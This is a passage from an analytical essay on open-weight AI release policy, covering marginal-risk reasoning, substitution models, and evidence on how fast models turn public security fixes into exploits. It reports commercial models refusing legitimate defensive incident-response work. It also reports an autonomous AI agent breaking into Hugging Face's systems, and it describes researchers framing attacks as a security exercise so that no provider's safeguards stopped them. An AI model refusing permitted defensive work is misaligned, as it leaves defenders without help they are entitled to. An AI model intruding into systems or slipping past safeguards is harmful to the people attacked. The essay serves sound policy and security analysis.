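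Duties on cloud providers are probably the most useful of these measures for Kimi K3, because few people can run it without renting hardware. They are less useful for GLM-5.3, which already fits on an expensive desktop, and even less useful for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. That model has 320 billion parameters and, according to Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, outperforms GLM-5.2. A compressed version runs on a machine with 128 GB of memory, without involving a cloud company.

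## Would the same capability have reached the public anyway?

Controls on hosting and hardware matter less if an equally capable model is about to appear anyway. A developer can then argue that publishing its own model only brings the danger forward by a few months. People used this argument before open-weight models could do much harm. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its full weights months later. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, part of the justification was that malicious actors could easily build their own.

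### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues turned the argument into a method in 2024. An analyst names the attack and the attacker, then works out how much of that harm already happens without open-weight models and which defences already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and lists the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies had not shown that open-weight models increased the risks, though the risks were not necessarily small.

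Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because hackers already had free tools for the job and the researchers knew of no case in which an attacker had automated it with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but somebody could now tune an open-weight image model to a particular person and pass it on to people with no skill.

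The conclusion about hacking did not last. It was based on the models of early 2024 and on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By August 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can build a complete attack on its own. A finding of low marginal risk applies only to the models and alternatives available at the time. Zhang notes that even at a single date, analysts need a shared baseline to compare results, and one is often hard to establish.

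### How long the wait would be

Commey asks how long each kind of actor would wait for an adequate substitute if the developer kept the model closed. In this economic model, a substitute arrives at a constant rate *λ*, so an actor who has already waited a year is no more likely to get one next month than an actor who has just started waiting. The average wait is 1/*λ*, or six months if *λ* is 2 a year.

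An actor may be able to get a substitute by several routes, such as stealing the weights, training a model on the closed model's answers, buying access through a middleman or downloading a rival's model. Each route has its own rate, and *λ* is the sum of these rates.

Commey's first proposition concerns the total time an actor has the capability, with later years counting for less at a discount rate *ρ*. If the model stays closed, the actor can expect

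*A* = *λ* / [*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)]

discounted years of access. *A* rises with *λ*, so keeping the model closed gives skilled attackers more access than defenders if the attackers find substitutes faster, and only then.

A release gives everyone access at once and for good, which is worth 1/*ρ* discounted years. Subtracting what the actor would have had anyway leaves the amount that the release adds:

1/*ρ* − *A* = 1/(*λ* + *ρ*)

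Suppose *ρ* is 0.05, so that access counts about 5 percent less for each year further in the future. If a substitute takes six months on average, the release adds 1/2.05, or about 0.49 years. If no substitute ever comes, *λ* is zero and the release adds 20 years.

The second proposition looks at a single date, *t* years from now. By then, the release has added

*q* exp(−*λt*)

to the actor's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that actor and exp(−*λt*) is the chance that no substitute has arrived. The table applies both propositions to three actors, with invented waits.

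| Actor | Average wait for a substitute | Discounted access added | Share of *q* still added after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | 6 months | 0.49 years | 14% |
| Defender | 18 months | 1.4 years | 51% |
| Casual attacker | none ever comes | 20 years | 100% |

A small chance of a very long wait can account for most of the time a release adds. If there is a 90 percent chance that a substitute takes six months on average and a 10 percent chance that none ever comes, the release adds an average of about 2.4 years, more than four fifths of which comes from the chance that no substitute ever appears. A developer may therefore be right that others will probably catch up within months and still badly underestimate what the release adds.

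The 20-year figure also depends on the discount rate. Commey's calculations use 0.35, which reduces the 20 years to 2.9 but hardly changes the six-month case. At that rate, access ten years from now counts for only 3 percent as much as access today, so the choice of rate largely assumes an answer to the question of how long a danger lasts. A better reason to reduce the figure is that defenders may remove the weakness that the model exploits. If that takes two years on average, and *ρ* is again 0.05, the casual attacker gets only 1.8 discounted years of useful access, even if no substitute appears.

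### Who gains most

A release adds little for people who can't use the model (small *q*) or can easily get another (large *λ*). People in between gain the most, which matches Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps experts who could not quite have found it themselves, weights help people who can't afford to train a model, and a tool that needs no skill also helps amateurs. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so many people who can download it gain little unless they rent access.

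Commey uses the same reasoning to show how withholding a model can backfire. A state agency or a large criminal group can steal weights or set up false accounts, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has to stay within the law and a budget. In Commey's baseline, if a model is withheld, skilled attackers wait a little over a year on average for the same capability, and defenders wait about 17 months. A year after a release, the release would still account for 39 percent of the model's usefulness to attackers and 50 percent of its usefulness to defenders.

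Those waits are assumptions, and different ones can reverse the result. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and skilled attackers at 0.2, a release adds 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders after one year. Even when attackers find substitutes much faster than defenders, a release can help them more if the model is several times as useful for attack as for defence.

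One incident gives some support to the worry about defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its unreleased research models. The response team asked commercial models for help with more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

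Still, most defenders are not analysing a live attack. A company that wants to check its own code can usually pay for a closed model better than any it could download, so it may hardly have to wait. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work or how long it takes to get an exception. Until then, the claim that withholding hurts defenders more than skilled attackers is plausible for emergency response and private data, but doubtful for routine security work.

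Casual attackers have few other ways to get a similar capability, so a release may give them nearly its full benefit even when a foreign intelligence service gains nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers, who are the hardest to influence.

Commey's propositions therefore do not settle whether to release a model. To compare policies, Commey assigns values to the benefits, the misuse and the lasting losses, and tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights at once is best in about half of them, keeping the model closed is best in 18 percent, and giving selected defenders an early copy is best in the rest. When Commey widens the ranges, keeping the model closed is best in 32 percent. These shares depend on the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities.

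### If every developer argues this way

The casual attacker's 20-year wait holds only if no other developer publishes a comparable model. In 2026 other developers usually did, matching most hacking skills within four to seven months. A rival's open release reaches everybody on the same day, including casual attackers with no other route. Commey's calculations treat each actor's wait as independent, so they leave out such shared events. Counting rival releases cuts the casual attacker's wait to perhaps six months, which means the original release adds about six months of access rather than 20 years.

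So for casual attackers, the substitution argument rests almost entirely on what other developers will do, which Shevlane and Dafoe argue a publisher should ignore. They accept that a publication matters less if attackers would discover the same thing themselves or learn it from one another, but they don't let researchers justify publishing on the grounds that colleagues soon will or already have. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, but the rule applies equally well to weights. In Commey's terms, it removes rival releases from *λ*, and the casual attacker's gain returns to 20 years.

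The rule is needed because companies can make the excuse that others would publish anyway true by acting on it. Suppose three companies can each publish an equivalent model. Each expects the other two to publish, concludes that its own release adds almost nothing, and goes ahead. All three forecasts are correct, but the public would not have had the model if all three had held back.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* puts the moral objection more bluntly. It argues that if a careless virus laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, discovering a second, equally careless laboratory does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. A commenter replied with an example about loss of control, in which each of three developers has an 80 percent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and the first such system has a 90 percent chance of doing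 so. The total risk is 89 percent with three developers and 86 percent with two, so the third adds only 3 percentage points.

The commenter meant to show that one developer's marginal risk can be far less than a third of the total. The example also shows why marginal risk is a poor guide for a group, because each of the three developers could truthfully say it contributed 3 points, and nobody would be accountable for the other 80.

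One company cannot carry out Shevlane and Dafoe's rule alone. If it withholds its model and its rivals publish anyway, casual attackers get the capability just as soon, and the company has given up the benefits of release. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when to release a model openly, but a shared standard is feasible because only a few companies publish weights near the frontier. The rule is also hard to defend for models that are already public. No one can recall those copies, so it seems reasonable to count them as substitutes, while treating forecasts of future releases with much more suspicion.

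Considering the whole field does not always favour withholding models either. The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) addresses roughly the same question and concludes that open release should be the default even at the frontier, since otherwise everyone must rent the best models from a few companies. It partly relies on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage, which was more plausible in August 2025 than after Claude Mythos Preview.

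### Small risks add up

Counting only the models that are already public avoids self-fulfilling forecasts, but it lets risk accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish any model that raises the risk by no more than 10 percent over what is already available. If each release reaches that limit, the risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1) and is almost ten times as high after 24, even though every developer followed the rule.

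The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recorded broad agreement that analysts should judge openness by its marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the concept but warns that small increases in risk can add up. Whether analysts notice this depends on their baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The fixed baseline shows the whole increase, while the updated one shows only the latest step. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use.

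When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes this comparison as a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. A year later, Thinking Machines used a higher baseline when it compared Inkling with the open-weight models of 2026, which were far more capable than those of 2025.

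Closed developers use similar comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in their safety policies. Some of these policies would let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. The companies reason that strict safeguards achieve little when a user can switch to the rival's model. OpenAI also promised to announce any weakening of its safeguards and to stay more protective than the rival.

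Williams and colleagues describe how standards might slip either gradually, in steps too small to attract attention, or suddenly, when one careless release gives several companies a reason to relax at once. An open-weight release could therefore make closed models less safe too, and comparing the new model with existing ones would not show that effect.

The number of releases is a poor measure of total risk, because a second model with exactly the same abilities as the first may add almost nothing. Risk grows mainly when capability grows, and defenders may improve in the meantime. But some risks do grow with the number of models. Two models with different strengths can succeed together where each fails alone, as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 did in simulated break-ins. Accidents, such as harmful advice to a vulnerable user, also become more common as more people use models with weak safeguards.

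### Helping the next developer

A release may also shorten the wait for the next, more capable model. Developers with less money can study published weights, train them further or use them to produce training data. DeepSeek published R1 along with six smaller models that it had trained to have some of R1's reasoning ability. Commey thinks the release helped several kinds of actor obtain a substitute for closed models sooner. But Commey's calculations leave this effect out, because they keep *λ* fixed and assume that actors do not learn from one another.

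The indirect effect could be large. Suppose that after a release, the next level of capability reaches the public in nine months on average instead of twelve. With *ρ* at 0.05, the public gains 0.23 discounted years of access to that level. The release itself added 0.49 years of access to the current level, so the indirect effect is nearly half as large, and it involves a more dangerous model.

Nobody has measured how much time a typical release saves other developers. Those developers also learn from closed models by training on their answers, and a shortage of computing power limits them even when they can download a model. A release probably saves them the most time when it reveals a new method or provides a better base model than they could train themselves, and little when the model is one of several similar ones. Releases also influence other companies' policies, as DeepSeek's success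 influenced Baidu's, so a developer that releases a model because it expects others to release theirs may help cause those releases.

### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* turns the substitution argument into a rule for open-weight developers by basing scrutiny on how a model's capability compares with that of the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A model level with them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by developers and users.

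The rule is a sensible way to ration effort, because good testing is slow and expensive, and a model that only repeats what people can already get easily adds little risk. But a closed model is often a poor substitute for an open one. An attacker who fears monitoring or can't get past the safeguards compares a new release with other downloadable models.

How much capability GLM-5.3 added depends on which model it is compared with. Its reported ExploitBench score was close to that of Mythos Preview, a closed model four months older, and by that comparison it would not need the heaviest scrutiny. But it scored far above Kimi K3, which people could already download, so it was a large step forward for someone who wanted to build attacks without supervision.

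Models are also judged against a frontier that keeps advancing. A model as capable as Mythos Preview would have called for the heaviest scrutiny in early 2026, but by 2027 it might count as well below the frontier with its capabilities unchanged. Less scrutiny is reasonable for its ability to find software flaws if software makers have repaired those flaws by then, but not for its ability to help with a pathogen, because society may be no better defended against the pathogen than it was a year earlier.

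Tse and colleagues partly answer the objection about accumulation with red lines, outcomes they consider unacceptable wherever the frontier stands. Developers should not release a model that crosses one until they have evaluated it again. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review regularly whether many small increases in risk have changed what is safe to release. Both measures answer the objection better than the distance rule does.

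But a developer has to test a model to learn whether it crosses a red line, and under the distance rule, models well below the frontier get the least testing. As the frontier rises, those models will include some with abilities that once caused widespread alarm. Elsewhere in the framework, Tse and colleagues say it is necessary to test what a maliciously retrained version of an open-weight model could do. Doing this even for models well below the frontier would solve most of the problem, but those models would no longer receive very light scrutiny.

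The rule answers Shevlane and Dafoe's question better than a developer's private excuse does, because it is a proposal for the whole field and people can judge it as such. If every open-weight developer followed it, open models could trail the closed frontier indefinitely with only moderate checks, however dangerous that frontier became. Some closed developers also consider open-weight models when they set their own safeguards. Microsoft's policy, for example, is to compare its models with the open-weight models already available. If each group bases its standards on what the other does, both can lower them without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable.

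The distance rule also leaves out how a release helps the next developer, since a model well below the closed frontier may still be the best base a smaller company can get. Measuring distance from the best downloadable model instead would fix much of this, and would put the most scrutiny on the releases that most help rivals and unsupervised attackers. The red lines would still be necessary, because a long series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, would pass either test.

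Current practice falls well short of any of these standards. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none.

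## How well does patching software reduce the danger?

A released hacking model becomes less dangerous if defenders fix the software it would attack, even if others publish similar models. Once a user installs the fix for a flaw, no model can exploit that flaw on that machine. But fixes take days or weeks to reach even well-protected users and months to reach many others, and in the meantime a published fix helps attackers. The model can also still find other flaws, so defenders have to keep finding them first.

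### What makes a weakness patchable

A weakness is patchable if defenders can remove it quickly and easily, and if the fix reaches most of those exposed. These tests come from Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether an effective fix exists, whether it removes the weakness fully, and how easily it spreads.

A programmer can correct a coding mistake in a few lines without changing what the program does, but a weakness in a system's basic design may have no such fix. A complete fix stops the attack from working at all. A filter that catches most attacks is a weaker defence, because the attacker can try again. A fix is harder to spread when more people have to act. The owner of a website can repair it once for every visitor, while a program on millions of computers has to be updated on each one.

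In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe judged that software flaws are usually easy to fix. Developers could often write a patch within weeks, the patch resolved the flaw completely, and automatic updates delivered it. Most of that still holds in 2026, but a few weeks is now a long time to wait for a patch because attackers no longer need weeks to build an attack.

### The life of a fix

Software flaws usually go undiscovered for most of the time they exist. In early 2026, Mozilla fixed a 15-year-old flaw in its Firefox browser, in the code that handles captions on web forms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how its engineers now search for such flaws. An AI model examines one part of the code at a time and must produce a test that demonstrates any flaw it reports, which eliminates most false alarms.

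Human engineers do much of the remaining work. They check whether the flaw is already known, judge how serious it is, and write, review and test a fix. Firefox's developers spend 27 percent of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that, across the industry, the number of reported flaws is growing faster than people can check, rank and repair them.

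The patch gap begins when the fix goes into Firefox's source code, which anyone can read. Mozilla still has to put the fix into a release, which Firefox then downloads in the background. The old version keeps running until the user restarts the browser.

Company computers can take longer to patch. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which manages Windows updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives these timings and describes Autopatch as probably faster than most alternatives.

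Part of the patch gap is outside the user's control. Someone who installs every Firefox update the day it appears is still exposed to flaws that Mozilla has fixed in the public code but not yet in a release.

### How a fix reveals the flaw

An attacker can compare a program before and after a fix, see what changed, and work out what was wrong. This is much easier than searching millions of lines for an unknown mistake, but until recently it still took a specialist. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 review by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. This delay gave defenders time to install the fixes.

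Developers try to hide clues about the flaws they are fixing. Mozilla, for example, describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements when it adds them to the public code, and keeps the detailed reports private until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

Keeping a software flaw secret gives less protection when attackers have capable AI models. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, starting with only a rough idea of it. Many open-source projects privately warn a few trusted parties before publishing a fix, and a leak from that group could now be enough for an attack.

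Defenders also give attackers more clues as they find and fix more flaws. Selected defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. Each published fix protects the people who install it, but attackers can study it before everyone else has installed it.

### Anthropic's study of known flaws

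In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues measured how well Anthropic's models could turn fixes into attacks. They chose 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages. The fixes were public for a median of 19 days before they were released.

For each fix, a model received the change to the source code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It did not get the private bug report or Mozilla's public advisory, and it had no internet access. The model first had to crash the old copy without crashing the fixed one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to build an exploit that read a secret file that the engine's restrictions should have blocked.

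Mythos Preview used 14 of the 18 flaws to crash the old copy and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. An attacker who started when the first of those fixes became public would have had an exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the repair.

Anthropic's other models did much worse at the last step, building an exploit. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the engine for 11 flaws but built only two exploits, and Claude Opus 4.6 built one. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, so an attacker using it would probably have built few of these exploits.

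The study left out much of a real attack. The researchers told the model which change to study and ran the engine on its own. In the full browser, a website's code runs in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, and an attacker needs at least one more flaw to get out. The attacker also has to bring victims to the page and avoid detection.

Keeping source code private slows this process but does not prevent it. Xiao and colleagues ran a second test on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, each of which could let a user with limited rights take over the machine. The models had only compiled programs to compare. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws and took full control with eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 per successful exploit. No other model took full control.

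This test also casts doubt on the common practice of saving time by installing the most urgent fixes first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, based on what human researchers could do. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and took full control with at least one.

Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the study. An ordinary customer would have had to get past them, so getting access to a capable model was still an obstacle for most attackers in June.

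### Epoch AI's Firefox and Chrome experiments

Z.ai removed much of that obstacle in August by publishing GLM-5.3. In October, Epoch AI tested whether the model could exploit the patch gap in the full Firefox browser. The set-up imitated an attacker with little skill or money (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*).

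The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told the model to look for fixes that were not yet in the release. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it then worked without help. It had to recognise which code changes were security fixes and choose which flaws to use. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

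GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per version, excluding preparation. Including preparation, Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox. Some of the preparation went into a realistic offline test environment that a criminal might not need, but a criminal starting from nothing would probably still spend more than $1,000 on the first success.

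GLM-5.3 could look through all the waiting fixes and pick an easy one, while Mythos Preview had to work on each flaw it was given. GLM-5.3's six successes out of six therefore don't show that it is better at this than Mythos Preview, which exploited eight flaws out of 18. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, so a model that fails on most fixes can still threaten every release. For example, if a model can exploit any given fix with a probability of 8/18, independently of the others, and five fixes are waiting, the chance that it can exploit at least one is 1 − (10/18)⁵, or about 95 percent.

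The published fixes were not enough by themselves, however. In all the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 combined a flaw from a public fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. The Russian site Linux.org.ru adds in *GLM-5.3* that the model found the unpublished flaw again each time. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. The fix breaks those attacks and should make later ones harder, but GLM-5.3 can still search for a replacement flaw.

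Epoch also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attempts with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They cite early test results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, although Moonshot says it reduced Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

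The experiment also shows that hosting companies would find it hard to monitor such attacks. The researchers told the model the task was a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. A law requiring providers to watch for abuse would help little here unless they became much better at recognising it.

### Can developers close the gap?

Ament and colleagues want developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move fixes from test versions to releases sooner. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private would remove the period in which even fully updated users are exposed, but it would not protect people who are slow to update, because attackers can compare the new release with the old version, as the Windows test showed.

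Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes enter the public code evenly through the week and all go into the next release, five in seven still wait more than two days, the time GLM-5.3 had for an attack. The six Firefox versions in Epoch's test were already less than a week apart on average, so weekly releases alone were not enough to stop the attack.

Releasing patches faster also leaves less time to test them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the large number of flaws found by AI could cause more outages if companies handle it badly. A hospital has good reason to delay an update while it checks that its equipment will keep working, even though the delay leaves it open to attack.

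### How long organisations take to install fixes

Browsers are close to the best case because they update themselves. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* looks more broadly at flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

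Culafi (2026), in *Verizon DBIR*, reports that organisations partly fixed another 58 percent of the flaws and left 16 percent alone. Even the best-resourced organisations fix only 30 to 40 percent in the first week, because they run many kinds of equipment, have too few people and have other work to do. The median number of catalogued flaws each organisation had to fix also rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop.

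*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of only nine days from detection to repair. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells security software and supplied the data on repairs. Verizon's median covers the time to fix a flaw across a whole organisation, so one forgotten server can add weeks, whereas the Qualys median seems to count each instance of a flaw on a machine separately.

The danger from a released model depends more on the machines that are patched last than on the typical machine, because a criminal who doesn't care which organisation to rob can look for one that has not updated. Four weeks after CISA added a flaw to its catalogue, 35 percent of cases were still open, up from 27 percent the year before. About 9 percent, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of a fix any time soon.

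Verizon's data end in November 2025, before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so they don't show how organisations have responded to those models. Attackers have already adapted. At the end of August 2026, one operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack print-management software. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. They broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries (Ezra and Zhang, 2026, *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*). An organisation that took the median 43 days to patch would have been nearly six weeks too late.

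Attackers are also automating the work of turning patches into exploits. Google's researchers found a program on an attacker's server that monitored popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, and then wrote and launched an exploit with no human involved (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*). The program poses a danger to companies with unpatched software (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*).

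Cheap exploits may also weaken a pattern that has helped defenders set priorities. Verizon found that the longer attackers leave a flaw alone, the less likely they are to return to it. After a year without attacks, a flaw was about as likely to be attacked as one that nobody had ever exploited. If attackers can have a model rebuild an old exploit for about a thousand dollars, they have less reason to abandon old flaws, and machines that missed a fix years ago may come under attack again.

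### Do the findable flaws run out?

A patch stops exploits that rely on the bug it fixes, but a hacking model can search the patched software for other bugs. The same GLM-5.3 weights that were used to attack Firefox in October can be used to search any code that Mozilla writes next year. The model itself would become less dangerous only if defenders left almost no bugs that it could find.

Firefox gives some reason for hope. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. Some of the flaws Mozilla fixed with the help of AI were 15 or 20 years old, so part of the jump came from clearing a backlog that had built up over decades, which defenders have to do only once.

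But by May Mozilla had still not found all the flaws in Firefox. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later identified 81 more unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). GLM-5.3 also found its unpublished flaw in September and October, after Mozilla had spent months searching with stronger models. This is probably the best evidence that scanning with a stronger model does not quickly remove all the flaws a weaker one can find. The evidence is limited because no one has said whether the flaw was old or came from recent code.

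A drop in the number of published flaws would not prove that few are left. Braun and Kerschbaumer point out that companies do not have to publish an identifier for every flaw they find themselves. Mozilla also recently began publishing a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds itself instead of grouping them, which raises its count without any change in the software.

A simple model shows what decides the outcome. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a program that one particular old model could find. New code adds *r* such flaws a month, and defenders find and fix the existing ones at a rate *s*, so that

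d*N*/d*t* = *r* − *sN*.

Over time, *N* settles at *r*/*s*. Suppose a program starts with 200 findable flaws, new code adds 10 a month, and *s* is 0.5, so a flaw lasts two months on average. After six months about 29 are left, and the number then falls slowly towards 20. If the defenders stop scanning at that point, the program will have 200 findable flaws again in a year and a half.

Checking new code before its release works better than scanning more often afterwards. In this example, doubling *s* halves the final number to 10, while catching 90 percent of new flaws before release cuts *r* to 1 and the final number to 2. Mozilla said in May that it planned to scan each change as it enters the code.

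Developers can also lower *r* by ruling out whole classes of flaws. After several researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox by the same kind of route, Mozilla changed the design to block that route by default instead of fixing each case. Its records show many failed attempts by AI models to use that route. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common memory errors. These changes take much longer than a patch, but attackers cannot get around them by finding another mistake of the same kind.

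Slow installation adds to the number of flaws a user faces. In the first version of the example, defenders eventually fix 10 flaws a month. A company that takes 43 days to install each fix has about 14 flaws on its machines for which a fix exists but isn't yet installed, plus the 20 that nobody has found. Those 14 are easier to exploit because their fixes are already public.

The calculation also assumes that the defenders' model can find everything the old one can. A stronger model finds more flaws overall but may miss some that a weaker one finds. Luck also affects which flaws a model finds. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it reproduced seven of them every time and the others less reliably or not at all. Repeated scans make up for bad luck, but not for kinds of flaw that the defenders' model consistently overlooks. Attackers can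 also raise *N* after release by giving the old model better software or further training.

When software has several layers of protection, scanning for flaws and fixing them reduces the danger faster than the count of flaws suggests. Suppose an attacker needs one flaw in the engine and one in the sandbox, and the old model can find 10 of the first kind and 4 of the second. That makes 40 possible pairs. If defenders remove half of each kind, only 10 pairs remain. A public fix that users have not yet received undoes much of this benefit, because it reveals one flaw and the attacker then needs to find only the other.

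An old model could therefore have few flaws left to find in a program whose developers scan every change with a stronger model and whose users update within days. Browsers such as Firefox may reach that standard, because Mozilla has free access to advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic and a large team to make repairs. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, thinks AI is advancing at a pace that lets engineers fix flaws before attackers use them. Josh Aas is less sure. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), written for the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, he says nobody yet knows whether developers can keep software secure enough, or whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

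Patching helps less with software that few people maintain. A volunteer project may have nobody to review many AI-generated reports, and a company may never scan the program it wrote for its own payroll. Fixing Firefox does not make such a program safer. If nobody has scanned it by 2028, GLM-5.3 will be able to find as many flaws in it as on the day Z.ai published the model's weights.

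## Which weaknesses cannot be patched, or only slowly?

The owner of a neglected payroll program could still pay someone to repair it. Weaknesses in human bodies, old pacemakers and trusting relatives are harder to fix, as is the exposure of secrets that a spy has already copied. A released model that can exploit these weaknesses therefore stays dangerous for longer.

### Vaccines and treatments

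For a new virus, the nearest thing to a patch is a vaccine. Scientists must design and test it, regulators must approve it, factories must make billions of doses, and each person must then get an injection. The fastest vaccine so far, for covid-19, took eleven months to reach approval. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, long after the virus had spread around the world. For some viruses even a long wait may not be enough, as there is still no vaccine against HIV after four decades of research.

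The G7 governments have backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In an unchecked outbreak where infections double every five days, one infection would become about a million in that time, after 20 doublings. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only five doublings, and one infection would become 32.

AI can speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, but Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, think attackers have the easier task. A protein that works as a treatment must bind to its target, be safe for the patient and be possible to manufacture in bulk, and most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these requirements. Public data on viruses is plentiful, while much of the data on toxicity and immune response is proprietary or missing. Production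 of a good design would also be delayed, because in July 2025 the United States had no standing capacity to mass-produce computer-designed antibodies. Feldman and Feldman want a system that can design a countermeasure in days and manufacture it in weeks, with regular full-scale rehearsals.

Their argument depends on the claim that designing a biological threat is comparatively simple. The experts who spoke to Transformer doubt that even the best virologists could yet design a lethal, highly contagious virus. An attacker is more likely to be able to obtain a known pathogen, and defences against some of these already exist. The US government, for instance, stockpiles enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. Officials would still have to notice the outbreak and vaccinate people, but they would not first have to spend most of a year developing a vaccine.

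### Surveillance, masks and clean air

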